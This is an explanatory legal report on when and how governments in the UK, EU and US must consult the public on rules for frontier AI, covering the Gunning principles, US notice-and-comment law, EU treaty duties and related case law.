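# Fair public consultation on rules for frontier AI: the legal standards in the UK, EU and US

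## What public consultation is and who makes rules for frontier AI

In a public consultation, a public body tells people about a decision it is considering, invites their comments, and considers those comments before it decides. The people and organisations invited or legally entitled to respond are called consultees. Governments consult on school closures, medicines, planning and taxes, and in recent years they have consulted on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The law often requires consultation. Even when it is optional, a court may quash the resulting decision if the public body consulted badly.

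Consultation differs from voting because the body running it keeps the decision. Officials may lawfully choose the option that most consultees opposed, so long as they have considered the objections with an open mind. A response from one engineer who spots an error in the proposal can matter more than ten thousand copies of a campaign letter.

Lobbyists, by contrast, choose when and whom to approach, usually in private, so nobody else can see or answer what they ask for. Private talks have much the same drawback when the government starts them. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed his proposals for international AI safeguards with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind. He may have learned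 a good deal, but people he did not contact had no chance to respond.

Expert advice also differs from public consultation because the government chooses advisers for their knowledge rather than their stake in the outcome. The UK's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. They can tell a minister what a model does when someone tries to misuse it, but they have no special authority on whether the country should accept the remaining risk.

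Some exercises are borderline cases of public consultation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), committed to working through possible new measures on AI incidents with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. This is consultation with a selected group, which does not include the patients and water customers whom the measures would protect. A parliamentary committee's call for evidence is open to everyone and looks like a consultation to those who respond, but the committee can only make recommendations.

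### Why courts care about it

The UK Supreme Court explained why public bodies should consult people in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), a case about a London council's cuts to council tax support. Consultation tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and has it tested. It also spares people the sense of injustice they feel when someone decides about them without hearing them. Lord Wilson saw a purpose underlying both of these, which reflects "the democratic principle at the heart of our society". He thought this purpose was especially relevant to a scheme that would apply to everyone in the borough.

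American judges give a list that overlaps with the British one. In a 2005 case about mine safety, the federal appeals court in Washington named the testing of rules through diverse comment and fairness to the people affected. It also said that objectors need a chance to put evidence on the record so that a court can later review the rule properly, a reason missing from the British list. The law firm Pinsent Masons also mentions trust in decision-makers, but that is more a benefit to governments than a ground for a judge to strike anything down.

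Each reason for consulting implies a different set of consultees. If the only aim were better decisions, a regulator writing rules for frontier AI could consult just a few dozen engineers. Fairness is a reason to include the developers whom the rules would bind and the people who would be hurt if the rules were too weak. These groups may live in different countries. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The democratic reason is the broadest, covering citizens with no expertise or other stake in the rules. One person may find a narrow technical consultation adequate and another may find it a sham because they have different reasons for consulting in mind.

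### Three legal systems

In the UK, judges have built most of the law on fair consultation case by case. No general duty to consult exists, however important the decision, as Pinsent Masons explains. A duty can come from legislation, or from a legitimate expectation, which is an expectation that the courts protect because a public body created it by a promise, an established practice or its published rules. Exceptionally, a duty arises because failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. But once a body does consult, even by choice, it must do so fairly. A consultee who thinks it has not can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully, as distinct from wisely. The courts' main yardstick is the four Gunning principles, which take their name from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

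- **Formative stage:** the body consults while the proposal can still change.
- **Adequate information:** it gives enough reasons for consultees to respond intelligently.
- **Adequate time:** consultees have long enough to consider the proposal and reply.
- **Conscientious consideration:** the body takes the responses into account, with an open mind, before it decides.

Meeting all four is not always enough. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the government ran an urgent, informal consultation that satisfied them. The Court of Appeal still held it unfair because the bodies consulted did not fairly represent the interests at stake.

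The United States instead has a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under the Act, a federal agency that wants to make a rule publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and publishes the final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. Lawyers call this notice and comment. It applies to legislative rules, which have the force of law. An agency may skip it for guidance and policy statements, and for a legislative rule when it has good cause, for instance because delay would be contrary to the public interest. The Act covers only agencies, so Congress and the President do not have to take comments.

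Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union obliges the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to carry out broad consultations with the parties concerned. The Commission's own guidelines and toolbox, known as the Better Regulation rules, give more detail on consultation and impact assessment. Dissatisfied consultees have mostly complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman can make a finding of maladministration, meaning that the institution failed to follow the law, its own rules or good practice. This can embarrass the Commission, but it does not annul any law or decision.

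In the UK, the duty to consult often depends on what the authority has promised or begun to do. In the EU, it depends on the Commission's role as proposer of laws. In the US, it depends almost entirely on the type of document the government issues, and a government that chooses a different type can have a much weaker duty to consult.

### The instruments and who makes them

Governments have used, or considered using, seven kinds of instrument for frontier AI.

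| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature; in the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, on the Commission's proposal | Everyone within its scope |
| Secondary legislation | Ministers, or the European Commission, under a power in a statute | Everyone within its scope, so long as it stays inside that power |
| Agency rule | A US agency, under a power from Congress | Companies and individuals, if it is a legislative rule |
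| Guidance | A department or regulator | Nobody directly; it explains how officials read the law or intend to act |
| Code of practice | Usually experts and industry, under a public body's supervision | Nobody directly, though following it may help to show compliance with a statute |
| Executive order | The US President | Federal agencies; companies only indirectly |
| Voluntary framework | Governments and companies, by agreement | Nobody; a company can decline or leave |

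**The European Union** has the most binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates frontier models as "general-purpose AI models". Since August 2025, companies that put such models on the EU market have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model, and developers may sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. The Commission can also change some technical thresholds by secondary legislation, including the amount of computing power above which it presumes systemic risk.

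**The United States** relies at federal level on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and the voluntary arrangements under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems have strong enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government 30 days to examine a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not require developers to get a licence, and it left agencies to define a covered model by 1 August. The report identifies a weakness in the scheme, which is that a major developer can refuse to take part.

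Despite the voluntary approach, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same researchers. An instruction to one company fits none of the seven rows of the table, and it leaves even less room for public comment than an executive order does. When the researchers wrote in July 2026, mandatory testing before release had only been proposed in Congress. California has gone further than Congress, and its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026.

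**The United Kingdom** has no frontier AI statute. General law on data protection, equality, consumer protection and product safety applies to AI, and Pinsent Masons describes how regulators in each sector apply it with regard to five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. For the most advanced models, the main instrument is voluntary cooperation between developers and the AI Security Institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. The gaps it listed include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment.

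Britain has been discussing binding rules for developers for nearly three years. The Conservative government first set out its thinking on them in February 2024, in the announcement *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Labour, which took office that July, promised a bill but has not introduced it. Burnham now wants the G20 countries to agree first, with a target of November 2027, although he accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards sooner. His business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December 2026. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a legal duty of independent testing before release and warned that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed its own law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still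 set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

They disagree about whether to have a statute at all. Nobody is generally obliged to consult on leaving the law as it is, so the public may have no right to comment on the British choice with the largest consequences for frontier AI.

Ministers are meanwhile weighing narrower measures, mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and digital providers. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was considering how the regime could address loss of control over AI systems and near-miss reporting. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents, to be followed by secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Bill was not yet law at the start of December, and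 Business Quarter reported in *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) that the Lords would take up the Commons' amendments on 7 December. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

That sequence is common in British lawmaking. Parliament grants ministers a broad power, and they later decide in regulations which companies must report what, and to whom. The later stage often matters most to consultees, because the details are still open and the courts can quash regulations for poor consultation, though they will not strike down an Act of Parliament on that ground.

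### Six questions to ask of any consultation

The UK, EU and US use different terms and enforce their standards very differently, but anyone running or judging a consultation on frontier AI can ask the same questions in all three.

1. **Was it required?** A statute, a treaty, a promise or the type of instrument may have created a duty, and if the government made the rule without consulting, this is where any challenge begins.
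2. **Was it early enough?** The proposal must still have been open to change, in the minds of the people deciding as well as on paper.
3. **Did consultees have enough information?** They need to know what the government proposes and why, including the evidence it relies on.
4. **Was it long and wide enough?** Four weeks may suit a cloud provider with a legal department and defeat a small charity, and a generous deadline is no help to people whom nobody told.
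5. **Did the decision-maker weigh the responses?** The final text and the published reasons are usually the best evidence of that.
6. **Could anyone challenge it?** The answer depends on who may complain, to which court or ombudsman, and whether that body can undo the rule or only criticise it.

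## When the law requires a consultation

The question of whether the law required a consultation comes before the question of whether it was fair. Many decisions about frontier AI fall outside any duty to consult, so a government can lawfully make them in private, though doing so may be unwise.

### Where a duty comes from in the UK

A UK public body need not consult unless a statute requires it, people have a legitimate expectation of consultation, or failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. The parties in the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and Others* (2023) agreed on these three exceptions.

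Intense public interest does not by itself create a duty to consult. After archaeologists found Richard III's skeleton in Leicester, a group of his collateral descendants argued that the justice secretary should have consulted the public on where to rebury him. The High Court ruled against them in 2014 because none of the recognised exceptions applied. The same reasoning would defeat a claim that ministers must consult on a frontier AI decision simply because it matters to everyone.

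Statutes sometimes require consultation. Planning law, for example, obliges local authorities to consult residents on certain applications, as Pinsent Masons points out. When Parliament lets ministers make regulations, it often obliges them first to consult whichever people they consider appropriate. Such a clause gives a challenger a firm legal basis, although it leaves ministers wide discretion over whom to consult. If the Act has no such clause, the challenger must show that the government promised to consult, that it had a practice of consulting, or that failing to consult was conspicuously unfair.

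**A promise to consult can be legally binding.** Ministers wrote in a 2003 white paper that they would not go ahead with new nuclear power stations without "the fullest public consultation". When they backed new stations in 2006 after a much more limited consultation, Greenpeace took them to court and won. General statements of good intent carry less weight. For example, the government has published consultation principles for its departments, but it states in them that they have no legal force.

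An established practice of consulting people can oblige the government to consult them. From 1947 the government consulted the trade unions at GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, before it changed conditions of service. Margaret Thatcher later banned the unions without consulting them. The House of Lords held in 1984 that the practice would normally have entitled staff to consultation, but the government won because it produced evidence that consulting first could have provoked disruption and endangered national security. Ministers might make the same argument for restricting access to a dangerous AI model without consultation. They would need evidence that the consultation itself would cause harm, for instance by giving someone time to copy the model.

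**Conspicuous unfairness.** In 2010 the education secretary, Michael Gove, cancelled school building projects on which councils had worked closely with his department for years. Six of the councils sued, and a High Court judge held that his failure to consult them was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. A developer that had long given the AI Security Institute early access to its models might make a similar argument if a minister suddenly restricted those models. Someone with no previous dealings with the department would find that argument much harder to make.

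### When a survey counts as a consultation

The dispute in *Eveleigh* began with a manifesto promise of a national strategy for disabled people. The Cabinet Office's Disability Unit launched a public survey in January 2021, with 113 questions, most multiple choice, and four boxes for comments. The government listed it among its "open consultations" online and told people that their views would inform the strategy. About 14,000 people responded. The survey did not describe what the strategy might contain. The strategy was published that July and ran to more than 100 pages.

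Disabled claimants argued that the survey was a consultation and that nobody could respond intelligently to proposals they had not seen. The High Court agreed and declared the strategy unlawful. The judge reasoned that the government could not avoid the duty by pointing out how little it had told people, because that would let a public body rely on its own breach.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The label on the exercise was irrelevant, it held, and what mattered was its substance. The Gunning principles apply only if two conditions hold:

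- The public body is proposing a specific decision that is likely to have a direct, usually adverse, impact on a person or a defined group.
- The proposal is early enough for responses to influence it, but has "crystallised" enough for the body to say what it may decide and why.

The survey met neither. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing reasoned that officials could not have given people details of a strategy that did not yet exist. Lord Justice Bean thought that applying the principles to a general survey would be "an unwarranted judicialisation of public life". At the hearing, he had tested the claimants' case with an imaginary one-page form asking disabled people for three ideas to improve their lives. Their barrister conceded that this would be information gathering, which made it harder to argue that a longer form with more questions was a consultation.

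The court's account of the facts is slightly oversimplified. In late March 2021, while the survey was still open, officials were planning "the next draft Strategy", so a draft already existed. In May they discussed a draft with leaders of disability charities and the chairs of regional networks. By then there was something to comment on, but only this selected group saw it. The court did not treat this as a fault, because no statute, promise or practice obliged the government to consult the wider public at that stage. A department under no such obligation can therefore ask the public open questions before it has a proposal, show the proposal to a few invited organisations, and publish the result without having to hold a Gunning consultation with the public.

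Lewis (2023), in *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations*, a barrister's note on the case, advises lawyers to ask whether the body is proposing a specific decision with a direct impact on the people it is consulting before turning to the Gunning principles. On that approach, a request for views on the risks of advanced AI would create no duties, but a proposal that developers report certain incidents within 72 hours probably would.

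Developers can meet the condition about a defined group more easily than the public can. A licensing rule would affect a few named companies, while the risk from a weak rule falls on millions of people who cannot say which of them it will harm. *Eveleigh* is also hard to reconcile with the Greenpeace case, which concerned national energy policy, although the government had made a clear promise in that case.

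*Eveleigh* also cast doubt on the usual view that a body which consults voluntarily must follow the same principles as one with a legal duty. That view comes from a sentence in *Coughlan*, a case from around 2000 about the closure of a care home, but the parties there had agreed on the point rather than arguing it. In *Eveleigh*, the government asked the court to hold that a voluntary consultation need only be rational, and the judges declined to decide. Laing and Lady Justice Macur found it hard to see why the Gunning principles, or something equivalent, should not apply where a body chooses to consult on a suitable decision. Bean thought it "far from obvious" that the rules should be the same. Because no frontier AI statute is in force, most British consultations on the subject will be voluntary, but a careful official will still follow the principles.

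### Why Acts of Parliament largely escape

Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The Bill of Rights of 1689 also protects a bill before it becomes law, because it stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. In 2008 the High Court rejected a claim by Stuart Wheeler, a businessman who wanted to hold the government to its promise of a referendum on an EU treaty. One of the court's reasons was that introducing a bill is part of Parliament's proceedings, so ordering the government to introduce one would interfere with them.

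Courts may therefore do little to enforce even a clear promise to consult before legislating, including ministers' promise to consult on a UK AI bill. MPs can punish a minister for breaking such a promise, or refuse to pass the bill.

### Section 553 in the US

Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*), an agency publishes notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either the rule's terms or a description of the subjects and issues involved. The agency must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Commenters don't have to belong to a defined group or be directly affected, as they might under *Eveleigh*. Interested persons can also petition an agency to make, change or repeal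 a rule.

Section 553 of the US Administrative Procedure Act, which requires notice and comment, does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters of agency management, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. The contracts exception could cover conditions the government attaches when it buys AI systems, although a separate procurement statute requires comment on many purchasing policies. Agencies may also skip notice and comment for interpretative rules, general statements of policy and internal procedure, and where they have good cause.

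Interpretative rules and policy statements make up much of what people call guidance, and agencies and challengers often dispute where guidance ends and a legislative rule begins. The federal appeals court in Washington set out a widely used test in *American Mining Congress* (1993). A regulation already required mine operators to report any diagnosis of an occupational lung disease. The mine safety agency then sent out letters stating which chest X-ray scores counted as a diagnosis. The court asked four questions:

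- Without the letters, would the agency have lacked an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
- Had it published them in the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects binding rules?
- Had it explicitly invoked its general power to make law?
- Did they effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

The letters would have been legislative if the court had answered "yes" to any of these questions. It answered "no" to all of them, so the agency had not needed to take comments. Similarly, if a binding rule required AI developers to report serious incidents, a regulator could explain in guidance, without taking comments, that a model's escape from its test environment counts as one. It could not use guidance to create the reporting duty.

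A document can have drastic effects and still not be a legislative rule. Legal Insurrection's *Biden Judge Blows Up Trump’s 75-Country Visa Freeze* (2026), a conservative blog's hostile account of a ruling, describes a State Department cable that affected visa applicants from countries including Ghana, Guatemala, Jamaica and Colombia. The judge held that she could review the order, but she sided with the government on notice and comment because the cable was an internal directive to State Department staff.

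### The President and foreign affairs

Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and challenged the way the government had counted federal employees overseas. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the decisive step in reallocating seats was the President's report to Congress, and that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress had not expressly included him, and the Court would not assume that it meant to.

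The protection for officials who carry out an executive order is weaker. Lower courts apply *Franklin* only where the President has final responsibility for the last step that directly affects people, according to *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026). Challengers can also sue the officials, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) confirmed in a case about a presidential proclamation that added $100,000 to the cost of an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee as an unlawful tax and because the Department of Homeland Security had imposed it without notice and comment, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Another federal court had earlier upheld the fee, so the point is not settled.

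Whether an agency must consult on its definition of a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 would depend on whether the definition binds anyone. The definition probably binds no one as long as developers can refuse to take part in the White House framework.

The foreign affairs exception could remove far more from public comment. In March 2025 the State Department (2025) published a determination by the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. If the courts accepted this, an agency could restrict foreign access to frontier models without consulting the public. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin’s Attempt to Redefine a ‘Foreign Affairs Function’*, expect the courts to reject it. They argue that courts have read the exception narrowly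 since 1946, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Donohue also finds that courts have narrowed the exception over time.

Migala (2024), however, sees growing confusion among courts about what the exception covers, and Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025) reports that agencies have claimed it more and more often. The visa-fee ruling is some evidence for the narrow reading, because the judge required notice and comment even though a charge on foreign workers entering the country clearly falls within Rubio's definition.

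### Export controls

The government does not need to win that argument for most export controls, because Congress has exempted them directly. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for the Export Controls Act of 2018 exempts functions under that Act from section 553 and from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets courts review agency decisions, so a company loses both its right to comment and its usual route to court. Before amending the export regulations, the President must notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain the reasons for the change. *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, a regulation of the federal firearms agency ATF, describes a similar exemption for arms exports.

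Under the previous export law, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section contained the same exemption, but it also said that controls should, where practicable, first be issued as proposals with a meaningful opportunity for comment. The 2018 exemption has no such sentence.

Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, agencies must hold a notice and comment period when they identify new technologies essential to national security. An agency that put frontier model weights through this process would have to take comments on whether they belonged on the list of such technologies. It could also impose interim controls, for instance by telling a single company that it needs a licence. Agencies can avoid the process by using their general export powers. The Commerce Department relied on those powers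 in January 2025 when it restricted exports of the most advanced closed model weights, and it invited comments only after it had issued the rule. Four months later, it announced that it was dropping the rule.

### Why US courts cannot ask for more

Where section 553 does apply, it sets the minimum procedure and comes close to setting the most that courts can require. In the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of reprocessing and disposing of nuclear fuel when licensing power plants. It relied on a survey by its own staff, which found the effects slight. An appeals court accepted that the commission had done everything section 553 required and more, but overturned the rule because it found the procedure inadequate for such an issue.

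The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). Agencies may offer extra procedures, but courts are generally not free to impose them, and any exceptions are "extremely rare". Judges can still examine whether the evidence supports a rule, but they generally could not order an agency writing a frontier AI rule to hold hearings or let critics question a laboratory's engineers. English judges have more discretion, because they can find a consultation unfair even when it meets all four Gunning principles.

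### The EU treaties

Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires broad consultation so that the EU's actions are coherent and transparent. Protocol 2 to the treaties, which deals with whether the EU should act or leave a matter to member states, adds that the Commission must "consult widely" before proposing legislation, except in cases of exceptional urgency. The protocol does not cover guidelines, codes or secondary legislation. Neither text sets a minimum consultation period or lists the documents consultees should receive.

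The Better Regulation rules supply that detail, and they carry some legal weight. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed in her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) to EU case law under which an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes internal rules. The Commission is revising the rules, and in April 2026 it distinguished major initiatives from "targeted" ones, which adjust existing law without significantly altering its objectives. Many future amendments to the AI Act could plausibly count as targeted, but Anjinho could not yet tell how much less the Commission would have to do for such initiatives.

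She also considered calls for evidence, in which the Commission invites information before it has fully developed its options. The Commission wants to rely mainly on these when it acts quickly. Anjinho was not convinced that they were enough, and thought people should also be able to comment on the Commission's preferred options once it had worked them out. The judges in *Eveleigh* also distinguished gathering information from consulting on a proposal, but they concluded that the government owed respondents nothing more.

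Individuals have few consultation rights that they can enforce in the EU courts. In *Atlanta* (1999), banana importers argued that the EU should have heard them before it changed its import regime. The Court of Justice held that the right to be heard in a procedure aimed at a specific person does not apply to general legislation. Consultees can rely only on duties set out in the treaties or the relevant legislation. A developer has a stronger position when the Commission makes a decision about it alone, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives it the right to be heard before the Commission takes an individual measure that would adversely affect it.

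The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds surprisingly few duties to consult the public:

- **Codes of practice (Article 56).** The Commission's AI Office "may" invite developers and national authorities to help draw up a code. Civil society, academics and other stakeholders "may" support the work.
- **Guidelines (Article 96).** The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of small companies, local authorities and the sectors most affected, but the article does not oblige it to consult them.
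- **Delegated acts (Article 97).** These are the secondary legislation by which the Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk. It must first consult experts whom the member states appoint. In a 2016 agreement with Parliament and the Council, it also committed itself to using public consultations when it gathers expertise for such acts.
- **Standards and common specifications (Articles 40 and 41).** The Commission must consult relevant stakeholders before it requests a technical standard. If it writes specifications of its own instead, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia.

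### Seven frontier AI instruments

| Instrument | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a compute threshold | No threshold exists in UK law. For future regulations, it would depend on the parent Act, a promise, a practice or conspicuous unfairness | Partly. The Commission must consult member states' experts, and its own commitments add public consultation | Yes, if an agency changes it in a legislative rule |
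| Statute on frontier developers | No duty that a court is likely to enforce | Yes. Article 11(3) and Protocol 2 bind the Commission before it proposes the law | No. Congress is not an agency |
| Guidance on which developers a rule covers | Usually no, unless a statute or promise requires it | Not under Article 96, and Article 11(3) applies only in general terms | No, if it only interprets an existing rule. Yes, if it creates new duties |
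| Code of practice | Only if a statute, promise or practice requires it | No firm duty. Article 56 permits wide participation without requiring it | No, while the code stays voluntary. Yes, if an agency makes it binding by rule |
| Export control on model weights | Only if a statute, promise or practice requires it, and national security may override an expectation | Partly. The Commission must consult member states' experts before it updates the EU control list | Usually no, because the 2018 Act exempts it. Yes, for identifying an "emerging or foundational" technology |
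| Order from the head of government to officials | No, unless a promise or practice requires it | No direct equivalent | No. The President is not an agency, though officials may need to take comments on binding rules that carry out the order |
| Voluntary testing framework | No, unless a promise or practice requires it | No specific duty, and Article 11(3) applies only in general terms | No. It does not have the force of law |

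## Consulting early enough and with an open mind

The first Gunning principle exists because people cannot influence a decision that officials have already made. Judges find it awkward to apply because they have to work out what a minister or council was really thinking.

### From two Brent schools to general law

In 1984 the London borough of Brent was reviewing its secondary schools because pupil numbers were falling. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, shows that an MP asked that May about the closure of three out of four named schools and learned that the council had not yet published proposals. The council later decided that two schools should close. Ministers expected education authorities to consult parents and teachers in the year before publishing such plans, and in 1985 Mr Justice Hodgson quashed Brent's decision because it had consulted unlawfully, particularly with the parents.

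Stephen Sedley, a barrister in the case who later became an appeal judge, proposed the four principles as the basic requirements of any sensible consultation, and Hodgson accepted them. Lawyers first knew them as the Sedley propositions, according to *The 'Gunning' Gap* (Jones, 2015). In July 1985, an MP asked whether the case would lead to a recommended minimum period for consulting parents, and the minister said no (Hansard, 1985).

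Hodgson's wording of the principles covered only "statutory proposals", such as school closures, but the courts extended them. The Court of Appeal endorsed them in a case about a Devon care home and again in *Coughlan*, where it dropped that phrase and referred to "the ultimate decision". The Supreme Court approved them in *Moseley* in 2014. Lord Wilson found it hard to see how anyone could reject or improve on the four requirements, according to the extracts in Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*. By then judges had refined them in about 150 significant cases, according to the Consultation Institute's *Closing a Gunning loophole* (2024).

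Judges do not apply the Gunning principles mechanically. Goudie's *Consultation* (2017) quotes a judgment in which Mr Justice Green called them "lodestars" for an overall assessment of fairness. The principles remain current law. Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed a London council's decision to close an adult education centre where 99 people with learning difficulties and disabilities studied, and told the council to follow the principles when consulting those students.

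### Leaning towards an option is lawful

A decision-maker may favour one outcome before consulting, which lawyers call predisposition. The law forbids predetermination, which means having already decided with a closed mind.

A dispute over policing in the West Midlands depended partly on that distinction. Since 2022 ministers had wanted regional mayors to take over the work of elected police and crime commissioners. On 6 December 2023 the home secretary, James Cleverly, wrote to the West Midlands commissioner, Simon Foster, that he had decided to transfer Foster's powers to the mayor. Two days later Foster's solicitors pointed out that a recent amendment obliged Cleverly to consult the public first. The government had apparently included that requirement by mistake, but it was binding. Ministers consulted from 20 December to 31 January, and on 6 February Cleverly made the same decision again.

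Foster argued in court that the result had been a foregone conclusion. Mr Justice Swift (2024), in *Police and Crime Commissioner for the West Midlands*, rejected that argument. The test he applied was whether there were "clear pointers" that the home secretary would not consider the question on its merits, and political support for the policy did not count as one. Foster relied mainly on internal papers:

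| Foster's evidence | The judge's reading |
|---|---|
| Officials presented their options as ways of "delivering transfer" of the powers | Once the first decision had failed legally, officials could properly look for ways to achieve the minister's aim before the May 2024 elections |
| They wrote of the "need to demonstrate" that ministers had properly considered the responses | The wording was awkward, but it was a reminder to keep evidence of compliance |
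| Their first timeline did not mention that ministers might decide against the transfer | Both versions of the timeline left time to consider responses |
| They circulated a draft of the legal order while the consultation was open | This was a precaution in case ministers decided to go ahead |

Events after the consultation opened helped the government more than any of these papers did. Officials began to consider responses as they arrived and evaluated them thoroughly in their advice of 5 February. Swift took this as evidence that Cleverly did not have a closed mind in December. He acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of Cleverly's own thinking, and the inference is not especially strong, since civil servants can analyse responses carefully for a minister who has already decided. Foster still won, because the consultation paper had not properly explained why the government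 wanted the transfer. *Home Office loses appeal over quashing of transfer* (Local Government Lawyer, 2024) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected the government's appeal, so the region was to elect a commissioner that May after all.

### Evidence of a closed mind

Challengers are more likely to win when they can show that the body had already decided. The Legal Action Group lists a 2009 case in which Barnet council's consultation was unlawful partly because the council had already made its decision. Announcements can also be evidence of this. Jones mentions a councillor who lost for predetermination after relying on his manifesto commitment to reopen a road. Politicians may consult on a policy they campaigned for, but they cannot treat the campaign promise as settling the matter.

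In a 2006 case about taxi licences in Watford, the High Court accepted that a council may consult while it has a provisional view. But once the council has decided "in principle" to adopt a policy and only the timing and details remain, it can no longer consult fairly on whether to adopt it. A government that has announced a licensing scheme for frontier AI could therefore consult fairly on the fee, but not on whether to require licences.

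A financial commitment may be harder to explain away than a draft legal order. Drafting an order for a possible decision takes few resources, but a department that signs a contract for equipment it would need only if the proposal went ahead, or approves a budget that already counts the savings from a closure, has given itself a reason to ignore objections. Such evidence is unlikely to be conclusive alone, because judges look at all the evidence together, but public bodies can easily avoid creating it. Clayton recounts in *There is no alternative* that Trafford council held five consultations in the run-up to its budget meeting in February 2015.

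A public body can also recover from a premature decision. Barnet proposed closing a nursery, then reopened the debate in the summer of 1993 and gave parents its reasons and a reasonable chance to respond. The court dismissed the parents' challenge because the council had been prepared to change course, according to vLex's *R v Barnet London Borough Council, ex parte B and Others*. An organiser that has decided too early has to reopen the question itself. Withdrawing the earlier decision in writing would be prudent, although Cleverly won on this point without formally doing so.

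### Open questions, several options or one preference

The Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018* tells departments to consult at a formative stage and not to ask about issues on which they already have a final view. But when the government was asked in Parliament what guidance ministers receive about keeping an open mind during consultations, it replied that there was "no firm guidance", as Parallel Parliament records. An organiser still has to choose how developed the proposal should be when people first see it.

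Consultation can start earliest if it asks open questions, and the answers can reveal problems officials had not thought of. An organiser that has proposed nothing is also hard to accuse of having already decided. But consultees may spend their effort on matters that never reach the proposal, and they have little legal protection. HSF Kramer's *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024) describes a challenge by a 12-year-old boy with special educational needs. A government green paper had asked how well a tribunal's remedies were working, without mentioning that the tribunal could not award compensation. Following *Eveleigh*, the High Court held that the Gunning principles did not apply. It also refused to treat the absence of a proposal as a proposal to do nothing, because claimants could make that argument almost every time a public body asked for information. A department that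 starts with open questions should therefore expect to consult again once it has a proposal, at least where it has a duty to consult on it.

Offering several options lets people compare costs and benefits and shows that the organiser has not settled on one, but it also makes the consultation longer and harder to answer. Clayton explains that courts do not require a body to consult on every conceivable option, because that would make consultation inordinately complex. A body also need not include options it regards as unworkable. When NHS bodies in north-east England reorganised hospital services, a campaigner argued that they should have consulted before discarding the option of keeping services as they were. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 2020, holding that only realistic and viable proposals for change had to be included, according to 11KBW, a barristers' chambers. An organiser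 can still close a question too early by leaving out a serious option. In 2002 the High Court held that the government had acted unlawfully by consulting on airport expansion in south-east England without including Gatwick.

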